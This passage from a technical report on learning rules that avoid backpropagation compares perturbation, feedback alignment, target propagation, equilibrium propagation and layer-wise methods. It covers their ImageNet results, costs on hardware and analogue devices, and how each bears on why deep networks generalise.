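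The largest jump in both tracks came from replacing random noise with a planned set of nudges called a Hadamard cycle. Each unit follows its own sequence of pluses and minuses, chosen so that any two units agree in exactly half of the trials. The chain needs only two trials. The first nudges both units up, and the second nudges the hidden unit up and the output unit down. For very small nudges, the hidden unit's estimates are −3 and −1, averaging −2, and the output unit's are −3 and +1, averaging −1. The interference cancels completely, whereas with random noise it only shrinks as trials accumulate. But units can no longer generate their own noise, because they need assigned sequences and a common clock.

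The entry that introduced the cycle also treats the attention pattern as fixed while it measures credit. This simplifies the calculation, because perturbing one token can no longer change how later tokens attend to it, but it loses part of the gradient. Later entrants recovered some of that part by separately testing attention's components and effects on future tokens. The tests of effects on future tokens brought the lowest loss below that of backpropagation with Adam.

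Another shortcut, identity-path credit, measures credit once at the top of the network and sends it unchanged to every block below. It relies on the running total that transformers, like residual networks, pass from block to block, because a change to that total low in the network also reaches the top directly. If a later block receives a total of h and adds 0.2h, the true error signal before that block is 1.2 times the one after it, but the shortcut treats the two as equal. The method resembles direct feedback alignment, except that it uses a sensible return path based on the network's design instead of a random one. Although the rules ban a backward pass, the shortcut builds in the simplest part of one, the slope of 1 along the running total.

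The fastest entries therefore provide little evidence of what a unit could learn from its own noise and one broadcast number, because much of their speed depends on knowing how the network is built. Q Labs acknowledges that most of the records refine earlier ones and suit this one setting. It expects larger models to need more fundamental changes. After the first ten days, it announced that both tracks would move from 10 million training tokens to 30 million.

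## What the methods share, how far each scales and what each costs

Hebb's rule needs only the activities of the two units that a connection joins. Every later method adds something to it, and the table compares what the seven families add. Each row draws on several versions of a method, so a single version may not have all the properties in its row.

| Family | What reaches an inner unit | Where it is local | Extra machinery | Exact gradient? | Largest task |
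|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact message passing | Error signals from the next layer | In space, if return connections match; not in time or phase | Matching return connections, stored activities | Always | Anything backpropagation can train |
| Separate feedback connections | An error sent through other weights | In space; some versions in phase | A second pathway, which may have to learn | If the return weights come to match the forward ones | ImageNet |
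| Target propagation | A value to reach | Mostly in space; not in phase | Learned inverses, periods of noise | Nearly, if the feedback learns the transpose and targets stay close | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels |
| Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation | A change in activity as the network settles | In space, if connections match in both directions; usually not in phase | Time to settle, plus error nodes or a second phase | In the limit of a weak nudge, or with frozen predictions | ImageNet |
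| Cortical circuit models | An error in a dendrite or from an error cell | In space, given suitable feedback weights; some in phase | Interneurons, error cells or burst counting | If feedback weights match and inhibition cancels exactly | Small subsets of ImageNet |
| Layer-wise objectives | A label, or a comparison between inputs | By layer or block, seldom by synapse | A classifier, decoder or score for every layer | No, only the gradient of each local loss | ImageNet |
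| Random perturbation | One score, to combine with its own noise | In space; in time with an eligibility trace | A broadcast, many repeated trials | On average, if the noise is small | Short runs on text, up to 243 million weights |

Al Mubasher and Awad drew up a similar table and found no family of methods that drops all of backpropagation's requirements and still learns as well across large and varied tasks. Some of their entries are more generous than those in the table here. For example, they count equilibrium propagation as free of weight transport, although its connections must have the same strength in both directions.

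### What reaches the inner units

In most of these families, the inner units receive information that depends on the network's output. This information is an error in message passing, methods with separate feedback connections and most cortical models, a value to reach in target propagation, and a change in activity in settling networks. In perturbation methods, each unit gets the information from the correlation between its own noise and the broadcast score. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) classifies learning methods by where their learning signals come from and how the network produces them.

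*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) turns one form into another, starting with noise and ending with error signals. The method estimates the forward weights with weight mirrors, and each unit estimates its own slope. The output error then travels back through the estimated weights. The weight changes closely matched backpropagation's on regression tasks, and the method learned handwritten digits in networks with up to four hidden layers.

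All these signals depend on both what the output should have been and how the unit affects it. A layer with its own classifier receives information only about the first. Suppose the chain's second weight were −2 instead of 2. The output would be −1, and the hidden activity would have to fall to raise the output to 2. Backpropagation would give the hidden unit an error signal of 6 and lower the first weight. A temporary readout with a weight of 1 would still raise the first weight from 0.5 to 0.65, because its error depends on the label but not on the second weight. The output would then move to −1.3, further from its target. Raising the first weight would help only once the second weight became positive.

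Layer-wise training therefore relies on later layers to adapt to whatever the earlier ones produce. It nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet but left a substantial gap in language models.

Mansur and Zylberberg's wide networks fit the general pattern less easily, because their hidden layers learned useful features without labels or signals from later layers. End-to-end training still reached a lower loss.

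### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Until 2018, most evidence for these methods came from tests on handwritten digits. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and several versions of difference target propagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One version removed the gradient shortcut that the original difference target propagation used for the last hidden layer.

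The team used fully connected and locally connected networks. In a locally connected layer, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. Convolution requires the same weights across the whole image, and a brain has no known way to keep synapses identical in this way. The team chose the networks to suit target propagation and then searched for good training settings separately for each method.

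Some of the alternatives came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with seven locally connected layers below the output, none did.

| Method | First guess wrong (%) | Not in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4 | 49.1 |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Difference target propagation | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| The same, without the gradient shortcut | 99.3 | 97.2 |
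| Backpropagation in a convolutional network | 63.9 | 40.2 |

Random guessing would get 99.9% of first guesses wrong, so target propagation had learned very little. Direct feedback alignment isn't in the table because its connections from the output to every hidden unit didn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processor. Bartunov and colleagues cautioned that better tuning or different network designs might help. Backpropagation also scored poorly, partly because a network without shared weights needs so many weights that the team had to make its layers narrow.

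### What has narrowed the gap

Several methods have since come close to backpropagation's accuracy on full-size ImageNet. The table compares each method's top-1 error rate with backpropagation's on the same network.

| Method | Year | Network | Method's error | Backpropagation's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on every layer | 2018 | VGG-11 | 32.4 | 32.1 |
| Weight mirrors | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
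| Kolen-Pollack rule | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Product feedback alignment | 2024 | ResNet-18 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 2026 | Ten-layer convolutional | 33.8 | 32.4 |

*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout et al., 2019) reports both of the 2019 results. In the same tests, networks trained with fixed random feedback got 98.9% of first guesses wrong, so nearly all of the accuracy in those two results came from learning the return weights.

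Copying only the signs of the forward weights also helps. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018) reported in *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* that feedback with matching signs could compete with backpropagation, and *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported that it performed well on ImageNet. But in Akrout and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, its error was 33.8%. The method still needs some way to copy the signs.

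*Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (Ji-An and Benna, 2024) introduced product feedback alignment, which makes the return path as a whole match the forward weight without any single return connection matching it. Errors pass through an extra group of neurons, arriving over fixed random connections and leaving over learned ones. Suppose the chain has four such neurons, with fixed incoming weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the forward weight is 2. Each outgoing weight changes by its neuron's fixed weight times the change in the forward weight. With decay, the outgoing weights settle at 1, −1, 1 and −1. The incoming and outgoing weights on each route then multiply to 0.5, so the four routes add up to 2.

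The match is exact here because the squares of the fixed weights add up to 1. Random weights approximately satisfy the corresponding condition if the extra group is large. In a test on digits, the extra group had ten times as many neurons as the layer that sent the errors.

None of these results shows that a method very different from backpropagation works at this scale. The feedback methods work by aligning the return path with the forward one, equilibrium propagation approximates the gradient, and the layer-wise method runs backpropagation inside each layer's classifier. All five networks are also convolutional, so they rely on weight sharing, which Bartunov and colleagues ruled out.

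Target propagation still has the clearest problem with scaling. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes later versions, including one that keeps its feedback weights fixed and often classifies images better than the standard method. But Al Mubasher and Awad's August 2026 survey still lists failure on ImageNet as the method's main drawback. The survey also reports that Dendritic Localized Learning, a rule inspired by dendrites, trains residual networks and transformers competitively on small subsets of ImageNet but has not scaled to the full dataset.

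Local rules are further behind backpropagation at learning across time. Networks trained with e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, but they generally perform worse than networks trained with backpropagation through time. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise their view if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or a large language model using a similar amount of computation.

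### Does a small angle to the gradient mean good learning?

Gradient alignment gives these methods a common measure. If u is the list of a method's weight changes and g is the list of backpropagation's, then

cosine = (u · g) / (‖u‖ ‖g‖)

With a return weight of 0.3, feedback alignment changes the chain's two weights by 0.03 and 0.05, while backpropagation changes them by 0.2 and 0.05. The angle between these two updates is 45°, which has a cosine of 0.71. For very small steps of equal length, the loss falls in proportion to this cosine, so feedback alignment lowers the loss 71% as much as backpropagation would.

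Papers also use "alignment" for the angle between the forward and return weights. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (2021) reports this angle alongside accuracy, and the angle was smaller with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Akrout and colleagues found that both kinds of angle stayed above 80° in most layers when fixed random feedback failed on ImageNet, so an angle that close to 90° is a good reason to expect poor results.

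A small angle between a method's update and the gradient is less informative, because some weights may still never learn. Suppose the gradient's entries for two weights are 1 and 0.1, and a method always changes the first weight correctly but never changes the second. The angle is under 6°, but once the first weight is right, the method makes no further progress. In a classifier, the remaining error may determine the result in difficult cases.

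Whether the errors repeat also matters. Node perturbation can learn despite a large angle between its updates and the gradient because its errors average out, whereas a fixed feedback path can produce the same error at every step. Some useful methods depart from the gradient by design, as Gauss-Newton does to make faster progress per update.

Hao and colleagues measured cosine and accuracy in four-block residual networks on CIFAR-10. They limited the size of each block's output, which kept the true gradient large enough to measure. They tested the two feedback alignment methods and two others that they built only for the comparison. In one, a helper network predicts the last block's activity from the current block's, and the slope of the resulting loss is the error signal. In the other, the helper predicts a single score, and the slope of that score is the error signal.

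| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cosine in the deeper blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 53.2 | about 1 |
| Helper predicts the last activity | 45.3 | 0.32 |
| Feedback alignment | 36.9 | 0.42 |
| Helper predicts a score | 36.0 | 0.68 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Blocks left random | 34.9 | |

Apart from backpropagation, the method with the highest cosine did barely better than leaving the blocks random, while one with half that cosine did much better. A small step in the activity predictor's direction also lowered the test loss 4.5 times as much as one in the score predictor's direction. This may be because the fall in loss depends on the size of the gradient as well as the angle, and each method had trained a different network. The experiment covered too few methods, and only one small design, to show how often cosine is misleading.

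### Why engineers want local rules

Update locking makes layers wait for their error signals. In a network of 100 layers that each take a millisecond in either direction, the first layer computes its activity and then waits 198 milliseconds for its error signal. The activities stored for the backward pass also take up more memory as the network gets deeper. Discarding some activities and recomputing them later saves memory but takes more computation. Training each layer on its own loss avoids both the wait and the growth in stored activities.

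Fetching a number from memory outside the chip can take orders of magnitude more energy than multiplying and adding it, as Pandey, Wu and colleagues note in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026). Training repeatedly moves weights, activities, gradients and optimiser state. If each connection could store and adjust its own weight, much of this traffic would disappear. Perin and colleagues also expect local rules to reduce traffic between layers if the hardware supports them.

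Analogue chips add another reason, because their components never match their specifications exactly. Suppose a chip's second weight should be 2 but is really 1.6. The output is then 0.8 and its error signal is −1.2. A computer that assumes a weight of 2 calculates an error signal of −2.4 for the hidden unit, but the correct value is −1.92. The calculated signal is 25% too large, and the same fault in ten successive layers would make it about nine times too large. Perturbation and equilibrium propagation avoid this problem because they measure how the actual device responds.

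### Results from physical devices

In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors, resistors whose conductance can be changed with voltage pulses. A conventional network turned each photograph of a bear into a list of 32 numbers, and a two-layer memristor network learned to identify which of four species the bear was from that list. Two versions of forward-forward reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same devices. The differences were within the variation between runs, and the trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month.

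The team physically read and changed every conductance, but a computer did the multiplications and additions for the two-layer networks. Two layers are also too few to test whether forward-forward loses accuracy with depth, as it did in simulation. The updates used 460 times less energy than the usual way of programming memristors, but this saving came from using single low-voltage pulses, which backpropagation can also use.

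*Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026) describes a simpler form of trial and error. The researchers changed the settings of magnetic components, kept each change that lowered the loss and undid the rest. A separate computer calculated the loss. The spintronic network told two types of drone apart with 100% accuracy. A single-layer network trained in software was just as accurate, so this experiment didn't test credit assignment across layers either.

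Larger analogue networks so far exist only in simulation. Pandey and colleagues used a rule closely related to equilibrium propagation to train simulated circuits of up to 13,664 transistors, while the largest such nonlinear circuit built by then had 32. A simulated circuit of 1,247 transistors classified small images of digits with 98.1% accuracy, or 96.9% with realistic noise and mismatched components. Both this circuit and the largest one connected inputs directly to outputs, without hidden nodes. A smaller circuit had hidden nodes, but the control voltages on the connections into them changed by an average of only 4.7 millivolts, compared with 546 millivolts for the direct connections. The simulations are therefore much stronger evidence that these circuits can learn with imperfect components than that they can learn through many layers.

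### The case for keeping backpropagation

Current chips suit backpropagation well. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers, and they process many examples at once. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that sparse, independently timed local updates use these chips less efficiently. Removing the backward pass doesn't necessarily save energy. In *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, Spyra and Dzwinel (2025) measured power use on an NVIDIA A100 processor and found that forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation.

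Mono-Forward, which trains one layer at a time with a simple classifier on each, did better. The table compares it with backpropagation on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained for about the same number of passes through the data.

| | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | CIFAR-10, Mono-Forward | CIFAR-100, backpropagation | CIFAR-100, Mono-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 61.4 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
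| Energy (watt-hours) | 5.39 | 4.32 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Peak memory (mebibytes) | 299 | 217 | 303 | 228 |

Spyra and Dzwinel also trained networks with Mono-Forward until they stopped improving. These networks were 3.9 and 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those trained with backpropagation, but they needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes, which used more energy than the method had saved. The processor was idle most of the time under both methods, so the energy savings may not carry over to large networks that keep it busy.

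Settling and repeated sampling take extra time and energy. On a graphics processor, two-sided equilibrium propagation took 12 times as long as backpropagation to train the ImageNet network. An analogue circuit could save much of that time because, as Montanari and colleagues explain, a physical device can settle through its own dynamics, without a computer calculating every step. Perturbation is harder to speed up this way, since each new trial still takes time and energy.

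Networks that run on imperfect chips don't always need to be trained on those chips. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) retrained networks using a model of the chip's flaws and fully recovered the accuracy of the ideal software versions, including a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of chips that compute with light, lists one model-based method as 30 times faster than training on the chip and using 4.5 times less energy.

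A chip's properties can change with temperature and age, making a model of it less accurate. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) combines the two approaches. Backpropagation first trains the network on a computer, then random perturbation adjusts its 1,796 parameters to a particular chip's flaws. Each adjustment takes 16 forward passes, and that number doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. The design reached a peak accuracy of 94.5% on handwritten digits, but only on a simulated chip.

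## What locality explains about deep networks' success across many tasks

Engineers use backpropagation to train networks that recognise faces, translate text, predict the shapes of proteins and play games. The local form of backpropagation largely explains why the same procedure suits almost any task. Generalisation, meaning that the trained networks usually do well on data from outside their training set, needs a different explanation.

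### Why one procedure suits so many tasks

A hidden unit adds up the numbers that come back from the units it feeds, multiplies the total by the slope of its activation function and passes the result on. These steps are the same whether the network is learning about faces or proteins. The task enters only through the data at the input and the loss at the output.

In the two-weight chain, the hidden unit computes its error signal the same way for different tasks, by multiplying the output's error signal by the second weight, 2. The chain's output is 1. If the desired output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the error signals are −1 at the output and −2 at the hidden unit. If the chain instead has to answer a yes-or-no question, its output becomes a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. When the right answer is "yes", the loss that classifiers normally use gives error signals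 of 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 at the output and 2 × −0.27 = −0.54 at the hidden unit. If the chain instead learns from rewards and receives a reward of 3 for answering "yes", a standard reinforcement-learning rule multiplies the output's signal by 3, which gives about −0.81 at the output and −1.61 at the hidden unit.

Backpropagation works on any network made of differentiable steps because, by the chain rule, the slope of the whole calculation is the product of the slopes along each route through the network, summed over all routes. An engineer who invents a new kind of layer only has to specify how it turns inputs into outputs and what its slopes are, and software can combine those slopes with the ones from other layers. Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers can therefore all use the same training method. The biological objections to backpropagation don't affect this argument,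 since a computer can supply matching return weights and store old activities.

Other methods are just as widely applicable. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring the loss works for even more tasks, since it doesn't need derivatives, but it is far too slow for a large network. Backpropagation is unusual in being both general and efficient. Its local form guarantees a correct gradient, but not that following the gradient will lead to a low loss, or that a network with a low loss will be useful on new data.

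### Many solutions fit the same data

Zhang and others showed in 2017 that convolutional networks can memorise random labels, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The same kind of network generalises well when the labels are real. In both cases every unit follows the same rule and the gradient is correct, so the form of the rule can't explain why one network generalises and the other doesn't.

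The labels matter, but so does which solution the network finds, because modern networks have so many weights that countless settings fit the training data perfectly. The chain has this problem too once we give it a second input. Suppose the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a desired output of 2. The weight to the output starts at 2 and learns along with the two input weights. After training with small steps, we test the network with the second input switched off.

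| Learning rule | Starting weights from the two inputs | Output on the training example | Output with the second input off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 and 0 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Feedback alignment, return weight 0.3 | 0.5 and 0 | 2 | 1.60 |
| Either rule | 0.25 and 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 |

All three networks have zero training error, but they produce different outputs for the new input. Changing the learning rule changes the output by 0.08, while changing the starting weights changes it by more than 0.5. The architecture could also determine the output, since a network that had to use the same weight for both inputs would always output 1. More data could determine it too, if a second training example had one input switched off.

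In a real network, all of these influences operate at once. Researchers disagree about which contributes most to deep networks' success, and the answer determines how much a local rule would lose by departing from backpropagation.

### Later layers correct earlier ones

One explanation credits end-to-end training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that a deep network learns a complicated function by building it out of simple ones, and that training the later layers improves what the earlier layers have learned. They give this example of a function to learn:

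x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Every layer in their theory squares its inputs, so an early layer can represent x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and a later one can build the smaller term from it. But an early layer trained alone is fitted to the whole function, and it can reduce its error by mixing some of x₃ into the feature that should contain only x₁, for example by computing (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² in place of x₁⁴. The later layers then build on this mixed feature. If all the layers train together, the later ones gradually learn the smaller term, which removes it from the remaining error, and gradient descent then removes x₃ from the early feature.

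In this failure, an early layer takes on part of the function that it can't represent properly. Wang and colleagues found a different failure in greedy training, where early layers discard information that later layers need.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of gradient descent can learn a class of such functions using data and time that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. Kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new example with the training examples under a fixed measure of similarity, need far more. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer residual network. They trained the first nine layers without the rest, then held some of those nine fixed and trained everything else.

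| Layers kept fixed | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First 9 | 69.8 |
| First 7 | 72.3 |
| First 5 | 76.2 |
| First 3 | 78.6 |
| First 1 | 79.9 |
| None (all layers trained together) | 79.3 |

The corrections had to reach back about eight layers to recover the full accuracy. They were also small. The weights before and after correction had an average correlation of more than 0.9, although both had almost no correlation with the network's random initial weights.

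This is good evidence that early layers need information from later ones, at least in networks of ordinary width. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, because a network with fixed layers may also fit its training images less well. The theorem applies to new data, but it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the function being learned has the same layered form as the network, and that each further layer contributes much less to the answer than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li defend the second assumption by noting that a network with two hidden layers can correctly classify over 75% of CIFAR-10 images, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. They cite evidence that deep learning fails to learn in this hierarchical way without such a drop in contribution.

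Under this explanation, a local rule needs some way for later layers to influence earlier ones, but it doesn't need the exact gradient. In the theory, early features improve mainly because later layers have accounted for part of the function, which changes the error that remains. Allen-Zhu and Li observe that most of the backward signal can therefore travel along the connections that skip layers, and they cite experiments in which residual networks did about as well when only those connections carried it. The identity-path credit in the Noise speedrun uses the same connections. Allen-Zhu and Li also count Belilovsky and colleagues' layer-wise method as hierarchical learning when its temporary classifiers have hidden layers, because those extra layers can correct the one beneath them.

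### Gradient descent, however the gradient is computed

Another explanation lies in gradient descent itself. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) starts from the fact that the overall gradient is a sum over training examples. Suppose changing weight 1 or weight 3 would improve the network's answer on one example, and changing weight 2 or weight 3 would improve it on another. If the effects are equally large, the two gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their sum is (1, 1, 2). Weight 3 changes twice as fast as the others because it helps with both examples. If either example were removed, weight 3 would still move in the same direction, but weight 1 or weight 2 would stop moving. Gradient descent therefore favours changes that help with many examples, and these are more likely to help with new ones.

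With real labels, many pictures of dogs produce similar weight changes. With random labels, the changes are much less similar, so the network has to memorise the examples one at a time. The argument applies to any method that obtains the gradient, whether by passing messages, weakly nudging the network or averaging over noise. It may also apply to feedback alignment, which also adds up a contribution from each example, if those contributions are similar where the true gradients are.

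One way to test how much gradient descent contributes is to compare it with random guessing. In the guess-and-check method, a program draws random weights until a network fits all the training data, then measures that network's accuracy on new data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used this method on small training sets, and according to Pakman and colleagues, the guessed networks generalised worse than trained ones.

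Guessing takes far too long with more than a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues instead used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how common each level of test accuracy is among networks that fit the training set perfectly. Each weight is either +1 or −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The table shows results on handwritten digits for a network with about 76,000 weights.

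| Training images | Typical network that fits (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

With 30 images, gradient descent found networks that generalised twice as well as the typical one, even though both fitted the training data perfectly. So how a network reaches a solution can matter a great deal. The advantage generally shrank with more data, although in a deeper network it grew again between 300 and 600 images, from 8.3 points to 12.6. These networks are tiny, and 13.5 points is still a large gap. The experiment also compares gradient descent with no learning rule at all, so it can't show whether a rule that roughly follows the gradient would keep most of the advantage or lose much of it.

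### Architecture, data and scale

The shrinking gap is also evidence for the volume hypothesis, which makes the learning rule secondary. The hypothesis is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that, if so, any procedure that lowers the training loss is likely to reach weights that generalise well. Feedback alignment or equilibrium propagation would then generalise as well as backpropagation, provided they could fit the training data.

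The architecture might create this imbalance. Many weight settings can produce the same simple function, while a complicated one may need a precise combination. Random weights therefore tend to produce simple functions, which often suit real data. Pakman and colleagues consider this bias towards simplicity the more basic explanation, because which solutions generalise well depends on the task as well as the network.

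The effect of architecture isn't always favourable. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a product of matrices has to match the known entries of a table and predict the rest. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and can do worse than gradient descent. But guess-and-check generalises better as the number of matrices grows, so whether gradient descent is necessary in this problem depends on the network's width and depth.

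The architecture can also make a much larger difference than the rule. In the MIT group's small networks, all five rules scored within about four points of one another on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-32 trained with backpropagation scored about forty points higher than the best of them. But direct feedback alignment did far worse than backpropagation in the ResNet-32, so a better architecture helps much less if the learning rule can't train it. Part of that shortfall may come from failing to fit the training data rather than from generalising badly.

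### Learning features without backpropagation

If generalisation depends on the features a network learns, then perhaps some other method could find the same features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a formula for what those features are. Let W be the weights of one layer, h the input to that layer, and f the network's output. After training,

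WᵀW ∝ average over the training examples of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

where ∇f is the list of rates at which the output changes as each entry of h rises. The entries on the diagonal are the easiest to interpret. On the left, each is the sum of the squared weights leaving one input. On the right, each is the average squared effect of nudging that input. A trained layer therefore gives large weights to the inputs that most affect the answer.

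In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85. In a network that learned to detect glasses in photographs, the first layer came to emphasise the pixels around the eyes. A second network, whose first layer kept its random weights, fitted the training images equally well but made many more mistakes on new ones.

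The right-hand side can be worked out for any smooth prediction method, even one without layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a Recursive Feature Machine around this fact:

1. Fit a kernel method to the training data.
2. Measure how strongly each direction in the input affects its predictions, on average.
3. Stretch the input along the influential directions, fit the kernel method again, and repeat.

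On the 121 tasks, this method scored an average of 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel method without the second and third steps and 79.4% for neural networks. Another test used pictures of planes and trucks with a small star in one corner, whose colour indicated the correct label. The kernel method fitted the training pictures perfectly from the start, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as it learned to emphasise the star. Similarly, a neural network trained on the same pictures had nearly perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy was still about 80%, and with further training its test accuracy rose to 99.4%.

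So a method can learn useful features without sending errors back through layers. It still uses a gradient, but one that measures how the output depends on the input, whereas backpropagation's measures how the loss depends on the weights. The machine learns only features of the raw input, like those in a network's first layer. Tabular data may not need deeper features, but photographs and language probably do, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave the nature of deep feature learning to future work.

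The formula began as an empirical observation. Beaglehole et al., in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, trace the match to the way gradient descent changes the weights. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, derive a related formula from the fact that training has stopped. If training includes weight decay of strength λ, and the loss (with the decay included) no longer changes with W, then

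WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ℓ)hᵀ

where ∇ℓ is the list of rates at which an example's loss changes with the layer's input. They also construct cases where the earlier formula is provably false and theirs still holds. A feature machine that uses their formula scored 85.2% on nearly the same set of tasks, about the same as the original.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network reached its final weights, so the formula holds for any learning rule, including a local one, that stops at a point the proof covers. But many points can satisfy the formula, and a rule like feedback alignment with weight decay won't necessarily stop at one of them.

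### How the learning rule changes what a network learns

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, address the effect of the rule directly. They analyse infinitely wide networks under gradient descent and several alternatives. For all of them, the prediction f on an example μ changes at the rate

df_μ/dt = Σ_ν K_μν Δ_ν

where Δ_ν measures the remaining error on training example ν, and K_μν measures how much learning from that example affects the prediction on μ. The same equation applies if μ is a new example, so the table of numbers K determines how a network generalises as well as how it learns. The learning rule affects K.

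The effect is clearest in the lazy regime, where the hidden features hardly change during training. Every layer contributes to K under gradient descent, but under feedback alignment a layer's contribution is multiplied by ρ for each step back from the output, where ρ is the initial correlation between forward and return weights. If ρ is 0.5, a layer three steps back contributes an eighth of what it would under gradient descent. If ρ is zero, only the last layer contributes, and the network learns exactly what it would if all its hidden layers were left random. Direct feedback alignment has the same limitation.

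In the rich regime, the features change and the return weights become useful. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve one case completely, a linear network with one hidden layer. They measure how strongly the hidden activities reflect the desired outputs, on a scale that starts at 1. With a target of 1 and a richness of 2, their formulas give final values of 2.24 for gradient descent, 2.39 for feedback alignment with unrelated return weights, and 1.72 for return weights that start as copies of the forward ones. The copied weights agree better with the true gradient throughout, but the features end up less suited to the task because the better feedback lets the network fit the target while changing them less.

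This is another reason to doubt that gradient alignment can rank learning rules. However, more feature learning doesn't always mean better generalisation, and Bordelon and Pehlevan say that how well these rules generalise is "yet to be explored".

Researchers need to stop each learning rule at the same training loss to compare them fairly, because otherwise a faster-training rule may appear to generalise better. Dangol (2026), in *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, made this comparison in simulated networks of adjustable resistors. The rules included equilibrium propagation, coupled learning, which holds the outputs slightly closer to their targets, and a variant called adjoint coupled learning, which trains much faster than the other two.

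The fast variant appeared to generalise better than equilibrium propagation when all three rules had the same training time, but it generalised worse at equal training loss. In circuits with eight nodes, it had the higher test error in 29 of 36 runs at one level of training loss and in 26 of 36 at a lower level, with median differences of 6.7% and 3.5%. In circuits with 50 nodes, the three rules were indistinguishable, with median test errors of 0.0208, 0.0209 and 0.0210.

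The starting point affected the learned function more than the choice of learning rule did. In circuits made only of adjustable linear resistors, different random starting conductances changed the function by about 16%, while switching from equilibrium propagation to the fast variant changed it by about 0.1%. The starting point also mattered more in the two-input chain. Circuits of 50 nodes are very different from deep networks, but the reversal at equal training loss is a reason for caution across this field. Most of the accuracy tables in this report compare methods after similar amounts of training or at their best results, so they mix differences in how well the rules fit the data with differences in how well they generalise.

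### The "secret sauce" argument

A 2018 argument about AI forecasting draws on the question of how the brain learns. It starts from two facts of the time: deep learning's successes all depended on gradient descent with backpropagation, and the human brain still did better at a wide range of tasks, while using about as much energy as a laptop and learning from far fewer examples than it has connections.

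One argument holds that if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, evolution must have found something better, so building human-level AI would require a major new idea and probably take a long time. If the brain does use backpropagation, evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution, deep learning is on the right track, and most of the remaining work is engineering.

As the original version of the argument acknowledged, the absence of backpropagation from the brain would point to a better method only if living cells could carry out backpropagation and evolution had a path to it. No animal has wheels, for example, but that doesn't make wheels a bad way to travel, because evolution may have had no route to them. The work on local rules is relevant because it makes a biological version of backpropagation look more feasible.

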